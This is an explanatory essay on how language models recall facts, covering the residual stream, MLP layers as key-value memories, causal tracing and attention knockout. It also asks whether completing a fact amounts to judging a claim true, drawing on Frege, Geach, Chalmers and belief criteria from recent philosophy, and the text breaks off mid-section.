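# Factual recall in language models and whether retrieving an answer amounts to judging a claim true

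## How a language model completes a fact

In research on language models, factual recall is the process by which a model continues a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" with the right word, here "Apple". The example comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), one of several studies of how the network gets from the prompt to the answer. Researchers now have a fair but incomplete account of that process.

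The same fact can also be put in a different prompt, "Beats Music is owned by Apple. True or false?" This prompt already names the owner, and the model has to give a verdict on the claim. That task is verification, whereas producing a missing name is completion. If "Google" replaces "Apple" in the prompt, the correct verdict changes from true to false, although nothing about Beats Music has changed. A completion prompt names no owner, so it contains no claim to accept or reject.

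When a model names "Apple" as the owner of Beats Music, it may be taking the claim that Apple owns Beats Music to be true, or it may only be retrieving the name that goes with "Beats Music" and "owned by". Taking a whole claim to be true or false is usually called judgment, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. The model's answer can't show which process occurred, because both could produce the word "Apple". Examining the network's internal computations may help, but following them requires a little technical background.

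### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two openly available models in the 2023 study, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. An answer may take several tokens, so that the first step towards "Washington" can be the fragment "Wash". Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

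$$p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

The vector $h_t$ is the network's final result for that point in the text. The matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ turn it into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. "True" and "False" are tokens too, so the same formula produces a verdict and an answer such as "Apple".

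These probabilities measure how likely each piece of text is to come next. After "Beats Music is owned by", words such as "the" and "a" take up some of the total probability, leaving less for "Apple", though neither contradicts Apple's ownership. The probability of "Apple" therefore need not show whether the model treats the claim as true or doubtful. The training objective doesn't settle this either. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical synthesis of research on network internals, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out that training a model to predict the next token leaves open how it arrives at its predictions.

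Each token enters the network as a vector, its embedding, and a stack of layers then adds to that vector. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running sum the name residual stream. Every position in the text has its own. For position $i$ and layer $l$ the update is:

$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

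The term $x_i^{(l-1)}$ is everything that has accumulated at this position so far, which the layer passes on unchanged. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ is what attention adds, using information from this position and earlier ones. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) adds, and it depends only on the vector at this position. Because layers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, later layers can still use what an early layer added. They can also cancel it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

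### Attention as the only route between positions

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position a head computes a query vector, and it compares this query with a key vector from every position it has access to. The better the match, the larger the weight $A_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head then adds to the residual stream at $i$ a weighted sum of what stands at those other positions:

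$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j^{(l-1)} W_{VO}$$

The matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what the head copies and in what form, while the attention weights determine which tokens it copies from. The sum stops at $j = i$ because GPT-type models block attention to later tokens, so information only moves forward through the text.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", the model forms its prediction at the word "by", a few tokens after the company's name. Whatever the model has stored about Beats Music has to reach "by" through attention, either directly or through the words in between. Researchers can therefore study recall by blocking a connection between two positions and checking whether the answer gets worse.

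Under the forward-only rule, nothing at the positions of "Beats Music" in the true-or-false prompt can depend on the stated owner, "Apple", because it comes later. If the network compares the stated owner with the one it has stored, it has to do so at "Apple" or later. Completing the fact doesn't require this comparison. These points follow from the architecture alone, which doesn't determine whether a given model makes the comparison or how well it does so.

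### MLP layers as key-value memories

If attention carries information about Beats Music, something has to put it there. The usual candidate is the MLP. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

$$m = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, and each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both fixed once training ends. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.) The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key. The function $\sigma$ typically suppresses weak matches, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to what remains. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the layer as a memory in this sense, and they looked at what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

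"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers randomly chose 160 of the model's 65,536 keys and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then searched the fragments for patterns and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows or time ranges, even when the fragments shared no wording.

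The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues translated each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the token that followed the text fragment that most strongly activated the corresponding key. They almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, against 0.0004 percent for a random guess. The values in the upper layers therefore carry predictions, although the top prediction does not match for most neurons. Each layer also combines many values. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. "Memory" is a reasonable word for this blend of hundreds of weak associations, though it can misleadingly suggest a card index.

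Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised example of how such a layer could store a fact. One neuron becomes active whenever the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Its value vector could be a mixture of directions, with 0.9 parts "San Francisco", 1.0 parts "completed in 1937" and 0.8 parts "designed by Joseph Strauss". Any mention of the bridge would add all three to the residual stream, even if nobody had asked where the bridge is. Real networks spread such associations over many neurons, but the same principle applies.

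Researchers still use this reading. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) bases its analysis of arithmetic on the same formula. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer as a knowledge retrieval module, but presents this as only "one interpretation".

Earlier work had traced individual facts to a handful of MLP neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to calling what these neurons store "knowledge". They applied the same search to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences, and found one neuron that stood out for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words appear in which surroundings. Some of these patterns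 may still encode facts, but finding the neurons behind an answer is not by itself evidence that the network stores the answer as a fact rather than as a pattern of wording.

### Fact triples and the three steps of recall

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). Some papers call the object the attribute. In a typical test, such as the one in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the prompt expresses $s$ and $r$, and the researcher checks which $o$ the model predicts. The network seems to store the two directions of a fact separately, although a triple looks like a single record that one can read from either end. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" each need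 a separate edit when one changes the model's stored association.

Based on experiments that disable parts of the network, Geva and colleagues describe three steps for prompts that end just before the object. In subject enrichment, the early layers, mostly through their MLPs, add many attributes of the subject, here Beats Music, to the residual stream at the subject's last token. In relation propagation, information about the relation passes to the last position of the prompt. In attribute extraction, at that position, attention heads in higher layers draw the requested object from the enriched subject. The parts of the network that together produce the object form the recall circuit.

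Later work complicates the three-step sketch without discarding it. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises findings that several mechanisms add their contributions to the same answer. According to *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), changing the relation also changes which heads read from the subject. The three steps describe GPT-style models, and the order of events depends on the kind of model. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In one of these, LLaDA-8B, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that the wording of the relation merges into the subject's representation in the first layer.

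In those models, recall can finish before the text contains a complete claim. The model first predicts "Apple" at the word "by", and "Apple" gets its own position only after the model appends it to the text. By then, however, the vector at "by" has received information about the subject, the relation and the object. Much of the dispute is about whether that vector represents the claim that Apple owns Beats Music or only the next word.

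### Why completions came to count as knowledge

The dispute matters because much of the literature attributes knowledge, and sometimes belief, to models based on their completions. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as knowing the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it successfully predicts the missing word in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Petroni and colleagues used this definition to compare language models with databases, and the models compared well. On a set of quiz questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences, the larger version of BERT had the right answer among its top ten candidates 57.1 percent of the time, against 63.5 percent for a supervised system built for the task.

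Scoring by rank relies on quite a loose sense of "know". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) counts a model as knowing at rank 3 that Tiger Woods is 45 if "45" is among its three most probable tokens after "Tiger Woods is". The model can meet this standard while giving two other ages a higher probability, even though only one of the three can be correct.

A model's answer can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Petroni and colleagues observed that a different sentence template could produce better answers, and they argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models know. This attributes failures to the prompt, but one could equally attribute them to the model, since a person who believes that Apple owns Beats Music still believes it when the question is reworded. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) concluded that models of this type were not reliable knowledge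 bases when researchers queried them through such prompts.

Meng and colleagues mention "other kinds of learned beliefs", such as logical and spatial ones, as a subject for later research, which implies that factual associations are beliefs too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) require more than a changed completion before they call an implanted fact a belief. The fact should also affect the model's answers to related questions, survive direct challenge and resemble the model's genuine knowledge internally.

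These choices of words reflect three positions. The first is that recall is already judgment, so a model that reliably produces "Apple" through internal links between a company and its owner takes Apple to be the owner. Beckmann and Queloz come close to this view when they count such links as a kind of understanding of the state of the world. The second is that recall is only association, and that Niu and colleagues' "token expression patterns" fully describe it. The third is that the retrieved object is something a network can use to form a judgment, if a further process compares it with a stated claim.

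## What a judgment would add to retrieval

These three positions differ over what a judgment requires beyond having the right content in mind. Discussions of this question usually start with the German logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished grasping, judging and asserting a thought in his 1918 essay "The Thought." Grasping a thought means having in mind something that is either true or false, judging it means acknowledging that it is true, and asserting it means expressing that judgment to others. Someone who wonders whether Apple owns Beats Music has grasped the thought but hasn't judged it. If she then looks up the answer, she judges that same thought to be true, but she doesn't assert it unless she tells someone.

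Frege illustrated the separation with questions. "Does Apple own Beats Music?" contains a complete thought, and the answer "yes" adds only that the thought is true. "Who owns Beats Music?" expresses no complete thought until somebody fills the gap, so Frege set such questions aside. Verification prompts are like the first question, and completion prompts are like the second. Filling the gap can still express a judgment, as it normally does when a witness is asked who owns Beats Music and answers "Apple." But someone playing a word-association game could give the same answer without judging anything.

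The British philosopher Peter Geach developed Frege's point in his 1965 paper "Assertion". The claim "Apple owns Beats Music" also occurs inside "If Apple owns Beats Music, then a Californian company owns it" and "It is not true that Apple owns Beats Music". A speaker can accept the conditional without any view about who owns Beats Music, and a speaker who accepts the negation rejects the claim. Yet the claim has to mean the same thing in all these places. Otherwise the conditional and the plain statement that Apple owns Beats Music would not together imply that a Californian company owns it, because the two premises would be about different things.

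This matters for the vector at "by", which has received information about the subject, the relation and the object. Suppose researchers showed that this vector encodes the whole claim, with Apple as the owner and Beats Music as the thing owned. A vector with the same content could occur while the model processes the conditional, the negation or a line of dialogue in a novel. The finding would show that the network represents the claim, but researchers would need other evidence that it treats the claim as true.

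### Beliefs in the weights, judgments in the activations

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies a similar distinction to neural networks. Propositional interpretability is the project of explaining an AI system by identifying its propositional attitudes, which are ways of relating to a proposition, such as believing that it is raining, wanting it to rain or supposing for the sake of argument that it is raining. The explanation has to identify the proposition as well as the active concepts, since "kill" and "humans" are active both in "Kill humans" and in "Don't kill humans". It also has to identify the attitude, because the system could hold the same proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition. A system that only supposes a proposition represents it without judging it true, as with the antecedent of Geach's conditional.

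Chalmers also separates standing attitudes from active ones. A person has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, whereas a judgment is active and happens at a particular time. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations would encode judgments. For Beats Music, we can therefore ask whether the trained weights amount to a standing belief about its owner, and whether a judgment occurs when the network processes a particular prompt. A network could in principle have the belief and complete the prompt without making the judgment.

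A network would not need to be conscious to judge a claim true. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. His simplest example is a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. In the same weak sense, a network could judge that Apple owns Beats Music if one of its states played the right role in its processing.

According to Chalmers, most theories of what gives an internal state its content appeal to information, use, or both. In information-based theories, a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions. In use-based theories, it represents cats if it drives further processing and behavior directed at cats. Few philosophers think that either information or use is sufficient alone.

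He applies this to causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to look for the activations that matter most for an answer. He considers it a limited form of propositional interpretability that relies almost entirely on use: a pattern of activity counts as representing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because it leads to the output "Paris". He notes that the representations seem fragile and tied to particular words, so that "cheese" and "fromage" are treated separately, and that each run tests one fact the researcher chose beforehand. Researchers also present the method as locating belief or knowledge, and in its current form it doesn't cover goals, probabilities or other attitudes. A more basic difficulty for the question of judgment is that causal tracing measures use by the effect on one predicted word, and someone who thinks recall is only association would expect the same effect.

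A stricter notion of representation narrows the gap without closing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables behavior towards the thing that survives small changes in circumstances.
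- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to navigate, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk. The enriched vector at the last token of "Beats Music" could meet them with respect to Apple. If it does, the network is doing more than looking up a string in a table. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether such representations are beliefs.

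### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for what else a representation needs to count as a belief. They are looking for an internal mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and whose output the model then uses in generating text. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

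The first is accuracy. On settled questions that we would expect the model to get right, the marks should mostly be right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy alone can't identify belief, because on any usable set of test sentences, being true coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to check online, and a state could be tracking one of those instead.

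Coherence requires the marks to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't. The marks should also extend to sentences joined by "and" or "or". But a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent, so coherence alone isn't enough either.

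Uniformity requires that researchers can read the marks the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A network that tracked truth by a different method in every subject would in some sense have beliefs, but they would be of little practical use.

Use requires the model to rely on the mark in a way that is appropriate for a belief. In one example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and it picks the umbrella. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now picks the newspaper, this is evidence that the state was working as a belief, because changing it altered a decision that depends on the fact. An edit that only made the word "umbrella" less likely after "keep people dry with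 an" would provide much weaker evidence.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that models represent the world and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief gives them more confidence in the kitchen, whereas someone who only imagines it has not. The states of a model with only pre-training, meaning training to predict text, are instead correct if they help to predict the text. An accurate internal model of the world would count as a success only because it helped with prediction, and a simpler, inaccurate one that predicted just as well would be no worse. On this argument, purely pre-trained models have no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful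 answers could change that, although Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can only reward what they themselves take to be true.

If judgments share this standard with beliefs, recall research on GPT-2 and GPT-J cannot be studying judgments. Both models have had only pre-training, so no circuit in either could form a judgment, whatever it computed.

Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison of training with evolution offers a good reply. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that truth is the standard for a predictor's states. But if a state can't be a belief because training favored it for its help with prediction, it is hard to see why human states that evolution favored for their help with reproduction should be beliefs. Chalmers adds that optimal prediction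 of the next word may well require generally true beliefs about the world. This disagreement is about a state's history and purpose, but experiments on a trained network can only examine what the state does now.

### Five tests of judgment

These arguments yield five tests that an experiment can apply to a candidate state in a network.

1. The state responds to the stated object. If the prompt claims that Google owns Beats Music instead of Apple, the state has to change accordingly. This comes from Frege, for whom a judgment concerns a complete thought, and the object is part of the thought.
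2. The state can come out either way. The same mechanism has to accept some claims and reject others, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's marking of sentences as true or false. Hofweber and colleagues build the same requirement into their measure of belief, which compares a model's tendency to say yes with its tendency to say no.
3. The state holds across wordings and negation. A paraphrase should leave the verdict unchanged, and "Apple does not own Beats Music" should reverse it. The source is the coherence criterion. Geach's argument explains why negation is a demanding case, since the negated sentence contains the whole of the original claim.
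4. The state doesn't accept incompatible claims. A network that accepts Apple as the sole owner should reject Google as the sole owner. This is the logical part of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence, and Hofweber and colleagues treat the same demand as a norm that applies to any system with beliefs.
5. The state guides later processing. Changing it should change what the model goes on to do with the claim, as in the umbrella example. This combines the use criterion with the use side of the theories of content that Chalmers describes.

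The list omits accuracy because a model that consistently judged Google to be the owner would still be making a judgment, even though it was false. Researchers do need accurate verdicts to find the state, since they have to compare it with known truths. The list omits uniformity because a network could use separate mechanisms to judge claims about companies and claims about numbers. It omits the truth standard because that standard concerns how a state came about.

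A network can pass these tests to different degrees, as people do. Nobody's beliefs are perfectly consistent, and Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make the notion of belief useful. Passing just one test proves little. For example, a retrieved "Apple" guides later processing because it affects everything the model writes afterward, but a word that came up in an association game would do the same.

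### One distribution or many

The difference between completing a fact and judging it also shows up in the arithmetic. Take a completion prompt with subject $s$ and relation $r$, leave out continuations such as "the" that don't name an object, and rescale the rest. The shares of the possible objects then satisfy

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid s, r) = 1$$

The objects compete. If the share of one goes up, the combined share of the others has to go down by the same amount. A verdict, by contrast, concerns one complete triple at a time:

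$$V(\text{true} \mid s, r, o) + V(\text{false} \mid s, r, o) = 1 \quad \text{for each } (s, r, o)$$

Here the probability for each candidate object is split only between "true" and "false". With $n$ candidates there are $n$ separate distributions, so the probabilities of "true" can add up to anything between 0 and $n$.

The table below gives invented numbers for two prompts, "A language spoken in Switzerland is" and "The violin maker Anna Roth was born in". Roth is also invented. Suppose she was born in Graz and the training text hardly mentions her.

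| Subject | Object | Correct? | Share in completion | Probability of the verdict "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | German | yes | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Switzerland | French | yes | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Switzerland | Italian | yes | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Switzerland | Romansh | yes | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Anna Roth | Vienna | no | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Anna Roth | Salzburg | no | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Anna Roth | Graz | yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
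| Anna Roth | somewhere else | no | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Romansh has a share of only 0.03, although the model in this example is almost certain that people speak it in Switzerland. Shares add up to at most 1, so if $k$ objects are correct, their shares can't all exceed $1/k$. With four correct languages, at least one gets 0.25 or less. Reading the share as a degree of belief would therefore make a well-known fact look doubtful.

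In Roth's case the two columns agree, but the answer is still misleading. Vienna is the most probable single town, so a model that always writes its most probable answer names Vienna. But the same model gives "Roth was born in Vienna" a 0.66 probability of being false, so it would classify that claim as false if asked to judge it.

Hofweber and colleagues show how to get a verdict probability out of an ordinary language model. Next-token probabilities apply to tokens, they note, while degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, apply to whole propositions. To get from one to the other, they ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, $as(p)$, and of all the ways of disagreeing, $ds(p)$. The credence is then

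$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.15 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.25 to evasions. Its credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. This calculation leaves out the evasions, which would otherwise make the model look less confident than it is.

This definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. A model with a habit of agreeing could have a credence of 0.9 that Apple is the sole owner and 0.9 that Google is. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow such cases, because they regard coherence as something a believer ought to achieve, not as part of what a credence is. They also note that the measure captures only "revealed" belief and would fail for a model that could lie. A "yes" is a predicted token like any other, so it too can result from a habit of wording. A verdict on a single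 claim therefore can't establish a judgment without the remaining tests.

### The case that recall already is judgment

Roth's birthplace gives the view that recall is judgment its best example. A person has exactly one birthplace, so coherent verdicts on all the possible towns have to add up to 1, just as the completion shares do:

$$\sum_{o} V(\text{true} \mid s, r, o) = 1$$

When a relation has only one right answer, such as birthplace or sole owner, the probability a model gives each answer as a completion can equal the probability it gives the matching claim of being true. A defender of the view that retrieval amounts to judgment can say that well-calibrated completion probabilities therefore already contain the model's opinion on every candidate claim, and that a separate verdict would add nothing.

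Still, the equality is only possible, and it depends on the completion shares reflecting how likely each claim is to be true, when they actually measure how text continues. "Beats Music is owned by" and "The owner of Beats Music is" may lead to different shares for "Apple" because writers use the phrases in different settings, and this needn't reflect any difference in confidence about the owner. Even if the shares matched the likelihoods perfectly, answering "Beats Music is owned by Google. True or false?" would take a step that completing the fact doesn't. The network has to pick out the share for the stated object, Google, and turn it into a verdict. If a network used its completion shares this way, recall would be supplying the material for a judgment, which is what the ingredient view holds.

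A defender could also appeal to standing beliefs, since people hold many beliefs that they seldom put into words. If weights can encode beliefs, as Chalmers suggests, then a stored link from Beats Music to Apple looks like a belief about ownership, and recalling it looks like activating that belief.

Hofweber and colleagues warn against confusing what a model knows with what people can learn from it. People can learn from a dictionary or from animal tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. A stored link needs some further feature to count as a belief, most plausibly an effect on many kinds of processing, including verdicts about whether claims are true. If the link only made "Apple" more probable after certain phrases, the model would be disposed to produce a word but not to judge a claim true. Conversely, if a model's verdict depends on how someone phrases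 the question, Chalmers would say that it makes different judgments at different times but has no stable belief.

A third argument comes from interpretivism, a theory that goes back to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett and that Lederman and Mahowald call interpretationism. On this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when assuming that it has them, and that it acts rationally, explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) illustrate this with two examples in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. A desire for coffee explains a person's purchase of coffee far more simply than the biology of their cells would, and it predicts well enough. On this theory, then, the person has desires but the apple doesn't. By the same test,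 a model has beliefs if they explain its answers well, whatever its circuits look like.

Lederman and Mahowald's evidence for beliefs in language models comes from invented names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for the person and state true facts under that name. GPT-4 described a "Marion Starlight" who took part in the French Revolution and the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution, which fits Robespierre. The hypothesis that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre explains this answer and predicts how the model would answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who puts some trust in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs.

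They also set out the rival view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, and passes on what people wrote without believing any of it. They imagine a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with a random one. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is meaningful but false, and which neither the program nor any person ever believed. So a program can produce a fluent factual claim without believing it.

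Interpretivism itself doesn't support inferring a judgment from a correct completion. When a model writes "Apple" after "Beats Music is owned by", a stored association explains the behavior as well as a belief does, and more simply. Belief becomes the better explanation only if it predicts the model's other behavior, such as rejecting Google as the owner or taking the ownership into account when giving advice. The five tests examine roughly these behaviors, so an interpretivist needs their results too. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. Behavior in games suggests that they might, but the data are not decisive.

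Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss the objection that language models merely memorize, and reply that networks can generalize. One small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by first memorizing its training examples and later switching to a general procedure that also worked on new sums. This reply works for arithmetic but not for facts like the ownership of Beats Music. Nobody can work out who owns the company from its name, so people and networks alike have to memorize the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that memorization is compatible with representation if representing something only means carrying information about it. If representation requires a robust model of the world or recognizable reasoning, memorization may rule it out. For arbitrary facts, then, the evidence for judgment has to come from what the network does with the memorized answer.

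### Factual connections as understanding

This helps clarify the position of Beckmann and Queloz, who seemed close to the view that recall is judgment. In their scheme, stored facts belong to "state-of-the-world understanding", a level above having concepts and below grasping general principles. A model has this understanding when a sentence such as "Marie Curie was a physicist" reflects an internal link between the two concepts and isn't merely a likely string of words. In their Golden Gate Bridge example, the link is just a set of fixed weights leading from the bridge to San Francisco.

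Beckmann and Queloz are thus claiming more than the association-only view allows, since the link connects representations of a bridge and a city instead of two pieces of text. But they attribute understanding, which they define as grasping connections, and their account of factual recall includes no process that evaluates a claim. Fixed weights can't vary with the object named in a claim or amount to a rejection of it. To explain negation, they suggest that an MLP layer can help encode that the bridge is not in Los Angeles by reducing the activity of the "Los Angeles" feature. This would make the model less likely to write "Los Angeles" after a mention of the bridge, but by itself it wouldn't produce the verdict "false" when somebody claims that the bridge is there. Their account fits best with treating stored links as modest standing beliefs, or as ingredients for a judgment.

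Their other example of state-of-the-world understanding comes closer to judgment. Othello-GPT is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that its activations encode whether each square is empty, holds the current player's disc, or holds the opponent's. The encoded state of a square can take any of these three values and changes during the game. When researchers altered it, the network predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. So the encoded state affects later processing in a way that fits its content. But the network computes each square's state from the moves so far, and nobody gives it a claim about a square to accept or reject.

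## Intervention experiments on the three steps of recall

The three-step account of recall rests largely on experiments in which researchers change or block something inside the network while it processes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", then measure how much less probable "Apple" becomes. In an experiment of the same kind, researchers altered the board position encoded in Othello-GPT, and its predicted moves changed to match.

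### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed the method that most later studies start from. In one of their examples, GPT-2 completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the network on this prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The network loses some of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
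3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the network finish.

If "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carries information that the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect at this early site was the new finding. Activations at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect in the final layers, as expected, because the network forms its prediction there.

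Meng and colleagues then tested the MLPs and attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also restored an activation in a low layer while holding the MLPs above it in their corrupted state. The activation lost its effect, so it had been working through those MLPs. Holding attention in its corrupted state made no such difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take a representation of the subject as input and output memorized properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

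The noise in the second run may push the network into states that no real text would produce. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) avoids this problem by swapping one subject for another. It replaces "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" before "professionally played", which changes the answer to soccer but keeps the prompt in ordinary English. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four diffusion models it examines, even though these models don't write from left to right. MLPs are dominant at the subject and attention is dominant at the answer.

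### Blocking the flow of information

Causal tracing shows where important information is, but not when it moves from one word to another. In their 2023 study of recall, Geva and colleagues examined when this movement happens, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Their prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues had built for testing changes to stored facts. For each model they kept only the prompts it completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

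The main tool in these experiments, attention knockout, cuts the link between two positions. It sets the link's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax function converts scores into weights. The link's weight is then exactly zero, so no information passes along it in that layer.

When Geva and colleagues cut the links from the subject's tokens to the last position of the prompt in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 percent. A reduction of that size would take the probability of "Apple" from 0.50 to 0.20. Cutting the links from the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about "owned by" therefore seems to reach the last position before information about Beats Music.

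A finer version of the experiment left only one of the subject's tokens visible to the last position. GPT-2 usually still gave the answer if that token was the subject's last, but otherwise the answer's probability fell by 50 to 100 percent. This is expected from the forward-only rule, because only the last token of a name has access to the whole name.

Some of the measured effect is unrelated to facts, because GPT-type models depend heavily on the first token of a text, whatever it is, and in many prompts that token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. In GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation across layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5 percent. The two peaks remained, but the larger figures overstate how much the answer depends on the subject and relation.

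Geva and colleagues also caution that information can leak past a cut. If they cut a link in layer 20, the same information may already have crossed in layer 15. They therefore cut links in several neighboring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In GPT-2, cutting the relation's links in a single layer had no noticeable effect, which suggests that information about the relation crosses in several layers. A large drop still shows that a link was important, but because cutting several layers doesn't rule out leakage, a link may be important even when the drop is small.

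### What the subject's vector contains

The vector at the subject's last token changes a great deal before the last position draws on the subject. Geva and colleagues examined what this vector contains using vocabulary projection, which takes the calculation that normally turns the network's final vector into scores for the next token and applies it to vectors from earlier layers. In layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark".

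They measured this with the attributes rate. For each subject $s$ they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words and short fragments, which left a set $\mathcal{A}_s$ of about 1,150 tokens on average for GPT-2. They then took the 50 top tokens $\mathcal{T}$ from the projected vector and computed the share that belonged to the set:

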